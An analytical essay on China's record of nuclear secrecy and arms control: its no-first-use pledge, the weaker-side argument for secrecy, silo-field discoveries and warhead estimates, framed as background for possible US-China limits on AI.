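# China's record on transparency and arms control, and what it implies for limits on AI

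## Transparency, verification and the argument of the weaker side

Arms control covers the agreements and habits by which states limit the weapons they build, hold or use. It depends on information, because few governments will give up weapons without some idea of what their rivals have and intend to do. China's record on providing that information is mixed. It has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but it has never published how many it owns. It has opened its chemical plants to international inspectors hundreds of times. When foreign governments press Beijing to say more about its nuclear forces, Chinese officials and scholars usually reply that openness favours the stronger side.

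How far that record applies to artificial intelligence (AI) now matters in practice, because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have begun to discuss the technology's dangers, most visibly at summits in 2026. Any limit they agreed on would have to be verified, and whether China would accept that depends a good deal on why it has refused checks on its nuclear arsenal.

### What a state can reveal and what it can promise

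Transparency of intentions means stating one's policy, such as when one would use a weapon. China's no-first-use pledge, the promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, is an example. Transparency of capabilities means disclosing what one has, how much of it and where. The United States gave information of this kind in 2010, when it announced that it had 5,113 nuclear warheads. Pacific Forum (2019), a research institute in Honolulu, contrasts that disclosure with China's silence.

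Chinese and Western specialists mostly disagree about whether transparency about intentions or about capabilities matters more. Wu Riqiang, who teaches international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, surveyed the Chinese side in a 2016 chapter for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. He found that most Chinese scholars put intentions first. They argue that Washington worries about North Korean nuclear weapons but not British ones, so capability alone cannot explain its fear. Western scholars answer that a government can change its policy overnight, or lie about it, while armed forces take years to change. Both arguments seem right insofar as the first concerns why a state feels threatened and the second concerns what it can safely rely on. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information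 Office, still ranks openness about intentions and policies as the kind with the most practical value.

Promises differ mainly in how far anyone can check them. A declaration, such as China's no-first-use pledge, is a government statement that outsiders must take on trust or reject. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misreading a country's actions without limiting its forces. In September 2024, for example, China told other countries before it launched an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, which made it less likely that anyone would mistake the test for an attack. Under a verified limit, the parties cap what they may have and agree on ways to check compliance. New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads (Wu, 2019, *Trilateral arms control initiative*).

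Arms controllers use the term "verification" for this agreed checking. According to the Carnegie Endowment chapter, Washington and Moscow exchanged, under their treaties, the numbers of their weapons and the map coordinates of their bases, and arranged on-site inspections of each other. They also left their missile bases uncamouflaged so that each could watch the other's by satellite. Diplomats call a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence its "national technical means". A limit of this sort requires a good deal of transparency about capabilities, which a pledge about intentions does not.

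### Three claims in one argument

The weaker-side argument is the claim that disclosure and limits cost the weaker party more than the stronger one. People tend to present it as a single thought, but it contains three separate claims:

- Disclosure helps an attacker find targets.
- Limits freeze an existing gap.
- Openness exposes weaknesses that invite pressure.

A person can accept any one of these and reject the others, and the evidence for them is uneven.

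*A Discussion of China's Nuclear Transparency Options*, a paper by Hui Zhang from the early 2000s, described a force of perhaps 400 warheads, of which only about 20 sat on missiles able to reach the United States. Those missiles could take up to three hours to fuel, so an enemy who knew where all of them stood could hope to destroy them on the ground. Uncertainty about how many there were, which Zhang called "quantitative ambiguity", protected them. An enemy planner who had located 20 missiles could stop searching if Beijing had announced that it owned 20 and the planner believed it. Without an announcement, there might be a twenty-first, and a single surviving missile could destroy a city.

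Disclosing the size of its arsenal poses little risk to a large nuclear power such as the United States, because nobody could hope to destroy the whole arsenal in one strike. Britain and France have small arsenals but can still publish figures, because each always keeps at least one quiet submarine on patrol, and knowing how many missiles a country owns does not help anyone find the submarine.

Alexey Arbatov, a Russian arms control specialist, finds this unconvincing in *Engaging China in Nuclear Arms Control* (2014). He argues that planners in Washington or Moscow would base a disarming strike on their own intelligence, never on a figure from Beijing, and that an official total need not include any locations. He suspects that China withholds its numbers as a bargaining chip. His objection is a good one against secrecy about totals, but it does not apply to secrecy about locations. Wu concedes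 part of it in the Carnegie Endowment chapter, where he wrote that a rough figure would not give an enemy enough to plan a disarming strike and recommended that China announce a ceiling of 300 or 500 warheads. So the fear of an attack justifies hiding exact numbers and positions, but it is much harder to see how it justifies official silence about whether China has hundreds of warheads or thousands.

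One complaint about treaties is that their limits freeze an existing gap. According to *Why Isn’t China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025), China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States 1,050 when China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The treaty set the same ban for both countries but left the United States with more than twenty times as much testing experience. Arbatov accepts this part of the Chinese case, at least as a forecast, predicting that China will not sign a treaty that enshrines American superiority in numbers and that the United States is unlikely to come down to China's level. China's official position is that the countries with the largest arsenals must make deep, verifiable cuts first and that the others should join "when conditions are ripe".

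This argument does not fully explain China's behaviour. Hotlines and launch notices do not limit forces, so they cannot freeze an imbalance, but China has been reluctant to discuss many such measures as well. Wu says that this has puzzled many observers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (2025), reports the Chinese reasoning that, given the no-first-use pledge, most risk-reduction steps would only weaken China's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. This is the same worry as the one about targets. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) quotes two American critics. Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon official in the first Trump administration, thought the Chinese "uninterested in meaningful steps", and Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute accused China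 of free-riding.

A fellow of the China Institute of International Studies argued in Beijing Review (2012) that a strong country deters others by displaying its forces, while a weak country that does so shows them where it is vulnerable. Pressure to be transparent can also do political harm. Xu Hui and Han Xiaofeng, two of the scholars in Wu's survey, describe a trap in which Washington demands openness, expects a refusal and then uses the refusal to discredit its rival.

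This last claim looks the weakest, because secrecy invites pressure too. Arbatov reports that in 2014 most Western estimates put the Chinese arsenal at around 250 warheads and some serious Russian ones put it at more than 1,100. He thought that if the higher figure were right, further American and Russian cuts would be impossible without a limit on China as well. Not all Chinese specialists defend secrecy. Yang Chengjun, whom the Carnegie Endowment chapter also cites, regards excessive secrecy as a sign of poor confidence.

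### Culture or position

The Beijing Review essay attributes China's secrecy to tradition as well as weakness. It cites Confucian moderation, Sun Tzu's maxim that all warfare rests on deception, and the old story of Zhuge Liang, a statesman who saved an undefended fortress by making the enemy suspect an ambush. The essay concludes that, given such traditions, China cannot realistically accept Western standards of transparency in full. Unlike the argument from weakness, this explanation implies that China would remain secretive even if it became strong.

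A state's strategic culture is the set of lasting beliefs and habits that shape how its leaders think about force and security. In *Cultural Realism* (1995), Alastair Iain Johnston looked for these beliefs in the Seven Military Classics, the main body of ancient Chinese writing on war, and in the Ming dynasty's campaigns against the Mongols. He examined the texts' views on how common conflict is, whether one side's gain must be the other's loss, and how well violence works. *Relational Strategic Culture, Strategy-Making, and China*, published by The Strategy Bridge, says he found two strategic cultures. One was an idealised set of preferences used to justify decisions in acceptable terms. The other guided policy and treated conflict as constant and force as effective. Johnston called it "parabellum", from the Latin maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. This outlook is not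 especially Chinese, and Johnston concluded that nations may differ less in strategic culture than proponents of the concept suppose.

The main dispute is over whether culture explains anything by itself. Johnston (2023), in *Caveat Emptor*, insists that analysts must test it against other factors before giving it credit. He also thinks that several strategic cultures compete inside China today, from a Maoist belief in struggle to a liberal faith in trade and institutions, and he warns Americans and Chinese alike against exaggerating how different the other is. Stevens

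*Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment* (2026) takes the opposite view. Following the strategist Colin Gray, it argues that culture is part of everything leaders do, so nobody can separate it from material conditions and measure it. That may be true, but then it is hard to say what would count as evidence against a cultural explanation.

People also disagree about how peaceful Chinese culture is. In the 2025 white paper, Chinese officials trace their arms control policy to a "cultural tradition of harmony". Stevens rejects the idea that China has been uniquely peaceful and points out that its own Academy of Military Sciences has counted 3,790 wars in Chinese history. Ford (2016), in *Realpolitik with Chinese Characteristics*, likewise sees calculations of cost and opportunity behind the official story.

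Wu argues that China's arms control tradition grew from its experience as the weaker nuclear power, and that a state in that position puts building up its forces and keeping them secret ahead of reassuring others. Secrecy about warheads is common, which lends this view some support. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, only three of the nine nuclear-armed states have ever declared the size of their stockpiles. China is one of the six that have not, and Sun Tzu's influence does not explain the secrecy of the other five.

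In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, writes that Chinese diplomacy treats trust as a precondition of cooperation, while Western practice expects rules and transparency to produce trust. The two sides can therefore wait for each other indefinitely, because American negotiators ask for data to build trust and their Chinese counterparts want trust before they hand over data. Xiao thinks this can change. Because AI makes intentions hard to verify and its risks cross borders, Xiao recommends starting limited technical cooperation, such as exchanging information about accidents, without waiting for general trust, which is unrealistic at present.

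History gives this some support. According to the Carnegie Endowment chapter, in the 1980s and 1990s China let American visitors into almost all its nuclear weapons research facilities and its test sites, knowing that some were intelligence officers. The visits ended after a 1999 US congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs. China was weaker then than it is now but more open in this respect, which is evidence against the view that weakness alone explains secrecy.

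### What each explanation predicts

If China's relative weakness explains its record, its behaviour should change as it grows stronger. Zhang predicted that once China had mobile missiles and submarines, its safety would depend on keeping their locations secret, and it could worry less about revealing how many it had. China should also be more willing to accept inspectors under a treaty that burdens both sides equally, because such a treaty would not lock in a gap between them. If culture explains the record, the secrecy should persist whatever the balance of power, and it should appear in chemistry and AI as well as in nuclear affairs. If Xiao's explanation is right, China should become more open when relations with Washington improve and less open when they worsen.

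These predictions are harder to test than they seem. Wu writes that estimates of China's stockpile rose from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, and that Beijing still gives no figure. Continued secrecy during this growth could support the cultural explanation, but weakness could also explain it. China remains far behind the United States and Russia in numbers, and its planners still doubt that enough of their missiles would survive an American first strike and get past American missile defences. This is a fair reply, but no evidence could disprove the weakness explanation if its defenders can always say that China is not strong enough yet.

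Persistence is also ambiguous, because a habit that began when a country was weak can continue after it becomes strong. *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* (Li 2015) describes a widespread Chinese belief that a country which lags in technology invites attack, and traces it to the First Opium War, which began in 1839. The belief is about a country's relative position, but it has become part of Chinese culture. Secrecy can also be a bureaucratic habit. When Wu wrote his 2016 chapter, no public map showed the headquarters of China's missile forces, although foreign leaders had visited it several times.

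The following cases, four from arms control and five from AI, test these predictions. The chemical weapons inspections are an especially useful test because China let inspectors in without waiting for trust between Beijing and Washington.

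## Secrecy about the nuclear arsenal since 1964

China's leaders decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1955, after the United States had threatened to use its own against China. President Truman said in November 1950 that Washington was considering using nuclear weapons to stop Chinese soldiers in Korea, and in May 1953 the Eisenhower administration threatened to use them to end the war, as the scholar Qiyang Niu recounts. Wu also cites American threats during the two Taiwan Strait crises of the 1950s.

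When China tested its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, the government issued a statement describing the bomb as a defence against American "nuclear blackmail" and pledging not to use it first. In the same statement, it called the previous year's test ban treaty a "big fraud" by the existing nuclear powers, according to *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* (Rust, 2025). China thus explained immediately why it had the bomb and when it would use it, but did not say how many it planned to build.

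At first, China remained vulnerable even with the bomb. In 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their common border, and the Soviet leadership seriously considered a nuclear attack. Wu (2013), in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, reconstructs the crisis from memoirs and intelligence records. A Soviet defector later reported that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, had urged the unrestricted use of nuclear weapons to "get rid of the Chinese threat". On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Most of China's top leaders left Beijing, and on 17 October Marshal Lin Biao put all the armed forces, including the nuclear forces, on alert.

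China's nuclear weapons did little to deter Moscow. They consisted of two slow bombers and a small number of DF-2 missiles, which needed fixed launch facilities and could reach only a few cities in the Soviet Far East. According to the defector, Soviet commanders worried instead that a large strike would start a world war and that a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting. Premier Zhou Enlai seems to have agreed. He told the Soviet premier that China would resist "to the end" but did not mention nuclear retaliation.

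Foreign opinion changed within a few years. In 1971 China began to deploy the DF-3, which had twice the range and which crews could move by road and launch without fixed facilities. By 1974 American intelligence analysts credited China with "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability" against the Soviet Union, partly because of concealment and mobility. Chinese leaders were less confident. Zhou had warned that the missile force might become an "empty shell", and until the end of the Cultural Revolution the force needed technicians from the factories or test bases to launch its missiles.

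Secrecy also hid this weakness. Foreign analysts could rarely tell whether a Chinese missile worked, and Wu thinks they probably assumed the worst and counted every deployed missile as usable. China therefore benefited in the 1970s from the same worst-case thinking that critics now call the main drawback of its secrecy.

### Surviving by staying hidden

Wu explains China's strategy with the idea of "first strike uncertainty", the probability that a country which attacks first will suffer nuclear retaliation. He lists four ways to make retaliation certain: build a great many weapons, keep a very quiet submarine at sea, launch missiles on warning of an attack, or keep mobile missiles moving at random. When he wrote, China did none of these. Its first missile able to reach the continental United States, the DF-5, entered service in 1981. China had four in 1992 and about 20 later. They were in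 fixed silos, so their survival depended on camouflage.

A calculation with illustrative figures shows how much this mattered. Suppose China has *N* missiles and an attacker has located a fraction *f* of them. The attack destroys each located missile with probability 0.9, and the missiles it has not located all survive. The average number of survivors is *N* × (1 − 0.9*f*). If China has 20 missiles and the attacker has located 30% of them, or six, an average of 14.6 survive, made up of the 14 that were not located and an average of 0.6 of the six that were. If the attacker has located all 20, an average of two survive, and the chance that none does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

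| Missiles | Average survivors, 30% located | Average survivors, all located | Chance that none survives, all located |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.6 | 2 | 12% |
| 600 | 438 | 60 | practically zero |
| 1,000 | 730 | 100 | practically zero |

Each force loses about 86% of its surviving missiles when exposure rises from 30% to 100%. A government left with 60 missiles can still deter an attack, because it can retaliate on a terrible scale, but one that expects to keep two might keep none. The same disclosure therefore weakens a small force's deterrent much more, and the case for secrecy weakens as the force grows.

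How much it weakens depends on the opponent. If the attacker fires two warheads at each located missile, and the two succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying each missile rises to 99%. The chance of destroying all 20 is then 82%, and a fully exposed force of 600 would have six missiles left on average. But an attack on 600 missiles would use 1,200 warheads, most of the 1,550 that New START allowed the United States to deploy.

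Missile defence also changes the result. Li Bin, a physicist who works on arms control at Tsinghua, argues in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* that an American first strike would leave China so few weapons that a small number of interceptors could stop them. Suppose each missile carries one warhead and the defence can stop 20. The force of 20 then no longer deters an attack, even if most of it is hidden, while the fully exposed force of 600 can still land 40 warheads after an attack that aims one warhead at each missile. A Chinese planner who took American missile defence seriously would want more missiles as well as better hiding places.

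All this concerns the missiles' locations, which a published total need not reveal. Hiding the total also helps protect a small arsenal. If an attacker has a 12% chance of destroying all 20 missiles it has located, an even chance that a twenty-first is hidden cuts its chance of complete success to 6%. Against hundreds of missiles, that chance is already close to zero, so publishing a total would barely reduce China's security.

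Like Zhang, Li Bin expected China to become more open as its nuclear force became harder to destroy. According to Wu's chapter in Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (Carnegie Endowment, 2016), Li's other reasons were global trade, the internet and commercial satellite images that made some kinds of concealment pointless.

The calculation does not explain why China kept a small, vulnerable force for decades when this undermined its ability to deter an attack, a question Fravel and Medeiros raise in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*. Wu answers that Chinese leaders thought the possibility of retaliation was enough. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons programme, wanted only "the rudimentary means of counter strike", and the leadership stored most warheads away from the missiles, putting political control of the weapons ahead of their ability to survive an attack.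 Wu argues that American planners treated uncertainty as a reason to build more weapons, while for China it reduced the number needed. If he is right, secrecy was partly a choice. China's weakness made secrecy useful, but secrecy also let its leaders avoid the expense and danger of keeping a large force on constant alert.

### The official position

The Chinese government has defended this policy with much the same arguments since 1991, when it told the United Nations Disarmament Commission that openness must not reduce any country's security. In 1993 Peng Qingyuan, a member of China's legislature, added that the countries with the largest and most advanced arsenals should disclose first, and that each country should choose the measures that suited it.

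China's State Council Information Office keeps to this approach in its November 2025 white paper. It ranks openness about intentions first and argues that nuclear transparency should help build trust between countries, take account of each one's security, and be voluntary. This makes China's openness hard to judge from outside, because a state that decides for itself what to reveal cannot fail to meet the standard.

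Chinese officials seldom discuss the size of the country's nuclear arsenal as directly as Fu Cong did in 2020. Fu, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that China's nuclear strategy required "a certain degree of ambiguity" about its numbers. Lo reports in *American hostility means China can't come clean on its nuclear arsenal* that Fu gave two reasons, Washington's "hostile policies" and its arsenal of 6,000 warheads. The size of the American arsenal supports the survival argument. Hostility is a different kind of reason because it could last however many missiles China built.

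The wording has since become a little more defensive. In May 2025 Chinese diplomats insisted that transparency "cannot replace nuclear disarmament", according to the foreign ministry's *Statement on Strengthening the Review Process Specific Issues* (2025). A year later the government warned that "inappropriate transparency may also undermine strategic stability" in the ministry's *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China's national report to a review conference of the treaty's members. In the same report the ministry promises as much transparency as national security permits.

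### What China discloses

China publishes a good deal, most of it about policy and history. It issued ten white papers on national defence between 1998 and 2019 and several on arms control. Since the 1980s it has also allowed official histories and memoirs that trace the whole course of the weapons programme. According to Wu's chapter, the government discloses most about its intentions, less about history, less still about existing forces, and very little about future plans.

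China officially shows its nuclear weapons mainly at parades. The strategic missile force first appeared at one in 1984. In September 2025 China displayed land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time, and in its 2026 report the foreign ministry names five types but gives no quantities. In March 2026 the government took diplomats from nearly 20 countries to the 816 plant in Chongqing, a nuclear facility abandoned when it was 85% complete. The ministry presents the visit as proof of restraint. It may be, but diplomats could learn little about China's growing nuclear force from a plant that closed long ago.

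Notices of missile launches are more useful to other governments. China and Russia agreed in 2009 to notify each other of ballistic missile launches, and in 2020 they extended the agreement by ten years. China has no such agreement with the United States, but it gave Washington and others about 24 hours' notice of its intercontinental missile test in September 2024. CSIS's *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* describes how China fired a submarine-launched missile some 7,300 kilometres into the South Pacific on 6 July 2026. China reportedly gave only a few hours' warning of this test, which the United States called "insufficient", according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch 25*. The Arms Control Association's *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* reports that governments in the region also protested.

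Some information gets out by accident. In 2014 a provincial environmental agency's website listed an inspection of a site for developing the DF-41, a missile whose existence no Chinese official body had yet confirmed. After the news spread, the page became inaccessible. A secret textbook on missile operations is now in several American university libraries. Wu regrets that China gets little credit for the information it releases, because so much of it comes out through leaks and news reports instead of formal statements.

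### What outsiders found

The largest discovery came from commercial satellite images, which showed three fields of missile silos that China has been building in its northern deserts since March 2020. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, count 320 silos in these fields (120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin), along with 30 more for older liquid-fuelled missiles in the mountains further south. The silos in these fields are about three kilometres apart, and those at Yumen and Hami are laid out in an almost perfect triangular grid. The Chinese government has barely acknowledged the three fields but has not denied that they exist.

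China camouflaged its DF-5 silos so well that Wu, writing in 2013, could not see them on Google Earth. Anyone can now find most of China's silos, but which ones hold missiles remains hidden. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100, but Kristensen and colleagues saw no widespread loading in images from several satellite companies.

That kind of ignorance can also protect a force. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that 100 of the 320 silos hold missiles and an attacker has 320 warheads. If the attacker does not know which silos are full, it must fire one warhead at each, and ten missiles survive on average. If it knows, it can fire three at each loaded silo, and probably no missiles survive. So even with a larger and more visible force, China has a reason to keep some details secret, though not the force's total size.

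The outside estimate of 600 warheads for 2025 comes from *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Their latest estimate, from July 2026, is about 620. The Pentagon put the stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024 and noted production had slowed, but it still expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Its last three annual reports omit an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035.

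These figures are less certain than they appear. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's number only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, although they have not seen that many missiles being loaded. They also estimate that just over 300 of China's 475 intercontinental missile launchers have missiles assigned to them, so the force that could reach the United States is much smaller than the warhead total suggests.

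Another method is to work out how many warheads China's nuclear material could supply. In 2013 Wu took an estimate of 1.8 tonnes of plutonium and 16 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, assumed that a warhead needs 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium, and got an upper limit of 450 to 640 warheads. After allowing for a reserve, he settled on 200 to 300. He also called claims by an American professor and a Russian general that China had thousands of warheads baseless, and he was probably right that it did not have that many. But by 2023 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, whose figures he had used, put the plutonium at 2.9 tonnes, although China had reportedly stopped making it for weapons in the mid-1980s. If so, the increase reflects a revised estimate and not new production, and that revision raises the upper limit based on plutonium from 450 warheads to 725.

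Outsiders also have less information than they once did. China has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017. It is building two fast-breeder reactors that by some estimates could yield 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 warheads if each uses the amount Wu assumes. China insists that the reactors are purely civilian, and some experts point out that they would be a very inefficient way to make bomb material. Regular reports would give foreign analysts a figure for the plutonium stock, though they would not settle what the reactors are for.

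### Planning for the worst

Critics object that secrecy makes other countries assume the worst and arm accordingly. After the July 2026 missile test, Drew Thompson of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told ABC News that China's intentions were uncertain because it had not matched its build-up with openness (*China test-launches ballistic missile from submarine in the Pacific*).

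American forecasts of China's arsenal have been both too high and too low. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency put the arsenal at 150 to 360 warheads and projected more than 800 by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s. More recent forecasts have been too low. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate", and Senator Tom Cotton concluded that it was fair to expect even faster growth (both quoted in Schneider 2026, *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*). The general's remark fits the last few years, but the 1984 and 1999 forecasts were too high. Americans can treat past underestimates as grounds for expecting more warheads, and without a Chinese figure they are hard to prove wrong.

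Wu replies that it is irresponsible to infer a huge hidden programme from silence. He argues that openness can ease only the tensions that arise from misunderstanding, so an accurate warhead count will not remove Washington's concern if that concern is really about China's growing power. Kristensen and colleagues likewise warn that American official assessments can reflect institutional bias, which better data might not correct. Yet Wu admits that overestimates of China's arsenal have turned some foreign scholars against further cuts in their own countries' weapons, much as Arbatov warned.

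American strategists are now discussing whether to deploy more warheads to target China's new silos. A second warhead for each silo would cut the average number of silos that survive an attack by a factor of ten. If China's secrecy about the size of its arsenal makes that deployment more likely, it weakens the force it is supposed to protect. Secrecy probably does not explain the whole American reaction, since the silos are alarming on their own.

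### Whether a surer force would bring openness

Wu's *Keeping Pace with the Times* (2025) is the fullest account of China's arms control tradition, and it adds protecting military modernisation to the priorities already described. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each feared that the other was about to strike, so both gained from hotlines and exchanges of information. China saw stronger powers threaten it and then propose treaties to restrain it, and its officials came to regard arms control as a tool of those powers.

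Wu thinks this tradition no longer suits a country with hundreds of warheads, and he wants China to revise it through "nuclear learning". This is a change in basic beliefs that would lead officials to see arms control as serving a shared interest in avoiding war. They could learn from China's own history, the Cold War and the war in Ukraine. Dialogues with foreigners help, particularly "Track 1.5" meetings, which mix officials with outside experts. These meetings let officers of China's missile force watch international nuclear discussions and gain confidence for official talks. The Pentagon stopped supporting the meetings in 2019 because the official talks had made no progress.

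Wu argues that Chinese strategists are unlikely to accept that they share an interest in reducing nuclear risks until they believe their forces can survive a first strike. He therefore asks Washington to restrain its missile defences and offensive weapons, and to accept that each country is vulnerable to the other. Rust agrees and suggests that the build-up may be creating an opportunity for talks on risk reduction, though he expects no early breakthrough and does not welcome the extra warheads.

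Others read the build-up differently. In its analysis of the white paper, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) concludes that Beijing cares more about making its deterrence relationship with the United States more equal than about arms control. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, thinks the motive was political. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises his view that Chinese leaders believed apparent weakness was inviting American pressure and wanted to undermine American confidence. If he is right, a force that could survive an attack would not be enough to make China open, because survival was never the only aim. China might display its missiles more often and still refuse to say how many it has. Zhao also notes that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know their government's nuclear strategy, which is a reason for caution about any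 scholar's explanation of it, including Wu's.

The record since 2015 does not yet support Wu's hope. China has more than doubled its arsenal, stopped reporting its plutonium, said almost nothing about its silos and published no total for its warheads. The advance notice in 2024 and the parade in 2025 suggest more openness, but the short warning in July 2026 makes advance notice look less like a settled habit. Wu can fairly answer that his condition concerns confidence rather than numbers, and that American plans for more warheads and for Golden Dome, a missile defence system covering the whole country, have kept that confidence low.

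## The no-first-use pledge and the refusal of numerical limits

China pledged in October 1964 not to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any ...". It has also promised never to use or threaten to use them against countries that have none, or against nuclear-weapon-free zones, which are regions whose governments have banned the weapons by treaty. Chinese diplomats have spent more than 30 years trying to persuade the other nuclear powers to match the no-first-use pledge.

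### Offers of a mutual pledge

In January 1994 China sent the United States, Russia, Britain and France a draft treaty under which all five would renounce first use. No treaty followed, but China obtained weaker statements, which its State Council Information Office lists in a 2025 white paper. Later in 1994 China and Russia declared that they would not use nuclear weapons first against each other or aim their strategic weapons at each other. In June 1998 the United States agreed to the commitment on aiming but not to the one on first use, and in May 2000 all five powers stated that they were not targeting any country.

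Crews "de-target" a missile by removing the target's coordinates from its guidance system. Other countries cannot verify this, and the crews can restore the coordinates within minutes. The de-targeting statements were more a sign of good relations than a limit on weapons.

The fullest recent version of the offer is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024), a working paper for members of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Each party would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against another party, and to support a separate treaty protecting countries without them. The agreement would last indefinitely, but a party could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The NPT has almost the same withdrawal clause, but requires three months' notice. The Chinese text requires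 no notice, so a government could leave the treaty on the day it decided to use a nuclear weapon first. It also contains nothing on verification. The text is only a list of elements for discussion, and negotiators could add both a notice period and verification provisions.

American governments have kept the option of first use mainly to protect allies such as Japan and South Korea, who might otherwise doubt that Washington would defend them against a large conventional attack. China's growing strength has made its offer of a mutual no-first-use pledge even less attractive to Washington. Tong Zhao writes in Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2026) that Beijing believes its conventional forces are beginning to outpace America's in East Asia. If so, a mutual pledge would rule out the first use of nuclear weapons with which Washington might offset that advantage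 in a war over Taiwan. But China first made the offer when its conventional forces were much weaker than America's, so the benefit it would gain now does not show that the offer is insincere.

### Judging the pledge from outside

Inspectors cannot verify a no-first-use pledge the way they can count missiles, because the pledge concerns a decision that nobody has taken yet. Analysts therefore ask whether China has organised its forces to retaliate after an attack or to fire quickly. They look at where it stores its warheads, how many units it keeps on alert, whether it can detect incoming missiles, and what its crews practise. A force that keeps its warheads in separate depots needs time to fit them, and foreign intelligence might notice the preparations. Training crews to sit out an attack in tunnels and fire afterwards is also consistent with the pledge.

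This evidence can show how fast China could break its pledge, but not whether it would. Many foreign specialists have still been persuaded by this evidence to take the pledge seriously, and the evidence is now changing.

In 2019 a Chinese nuclear expert told George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment that China did not keep warheads on its land-based missiles in peacetime. Perkovich does not name the expert in *What's in it for China?* (2019), but describes him as generally well informed. Two years later the Pentagon told Congress that China was moving towards launch on warning, which means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. It added that China's missile force had rehearsed this since 2017. In 2024 SIPRI judged that China might have begun to keep a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime.

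American intelligence agencies claim that China is developing everything it needs to launch its silo-based missiles on warning. In the 2025 white paper, Chinese officials confirm only that China is improving its "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". According to the Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), this falls short of confirming the American claim.

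An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target. China could not have launched its older missiles in that time, because they needed up to three hours of fuelling. It can launch solid-fuelled ones in time, but only if they already carry their warheads, so it cannot plan to launch a missile on warning while storing its warhead in a depot. It therefore matters whether the Pentagon is right that more than 100 of the new silos hold missiles. But even a satellite image of a missile going into a silo would not show whether the missile carried a warhead.

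Launching on warning is compatible with no-first-use as long as the warning is correct, because the enemy has fired first. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi point out that China might mistake an American missile test for an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real nuclear attack is one in 1,000 each year, and that the warning system produces a convincing false alarm once a century. Ten of every eleven alarms would then be false. A crisis would make a real attack more likely, but it would probably also make people more likely to misread a signal. Radar also cannot show whether an approaching missile is nuclear or conventional. China's leaders could therefore order what they believed was retaliation and become the first to use nuclear weapons. They did not run this risk when they planned to wait for explosions on Chinese soil before retaliating.

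American officials also worry about deliberate first use. China's DF-26 missile, which can reach most of the Asia-Pacific, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and Beijing has not said how many have nuclear roles. Zhao reports that American experts often assume most of them do. American officials also fear that China might use a nuclear weapon in a way it could call exempt from its pledge, such as a wartime nuclear test, a demonstration shot over the ocean, or a high-altitude explosion that disables electronics without killing anyone.

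Zhao himself expects China to keep the pledge. Chinese strategists expect the United States to remain the stronger nuclear power, so escalating to nuclear weapons would shift a war to where America's advantage is greatest. China also kept the pledge through decades of conventional weakness, when it had more reason to abandon it, and would face an international backlash if it dropped the pledge now. These are good reasons to think the policy is genuine in peacetime, but they are less reassuring about a war China was losing, which is the case that most concerns Washington.

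### Refusing limits, 2019 to 2026

China wants the largest nuclear powers to make verifiable, irreversible and legally binding cuts before it joins disarmament talks, a stricter standard than it accepts for its own forces. The white paper does not specify how deep the cuts must be, so Washington and Moscow cannot know when they would have met the condition.

The first Trump administration wanted China to join a three-way arms control agreement with Russia. Beijing declined an invitation to discuss it in Geneva in July 2019, and another to join American and Russian negotiators in Vienna in June 2020. Fu Cong of the foreign ministry said that China would happily take part if the United States cut its nuclear arsenal to China's level, which he knew Washington would not do. Zhao (2020) suggested that the obstacle was partly domestic, because China's arms control experts were scattered and had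 little influence without support from top leaders. He advised foreign leaders to approach President Xi Jinping directly.

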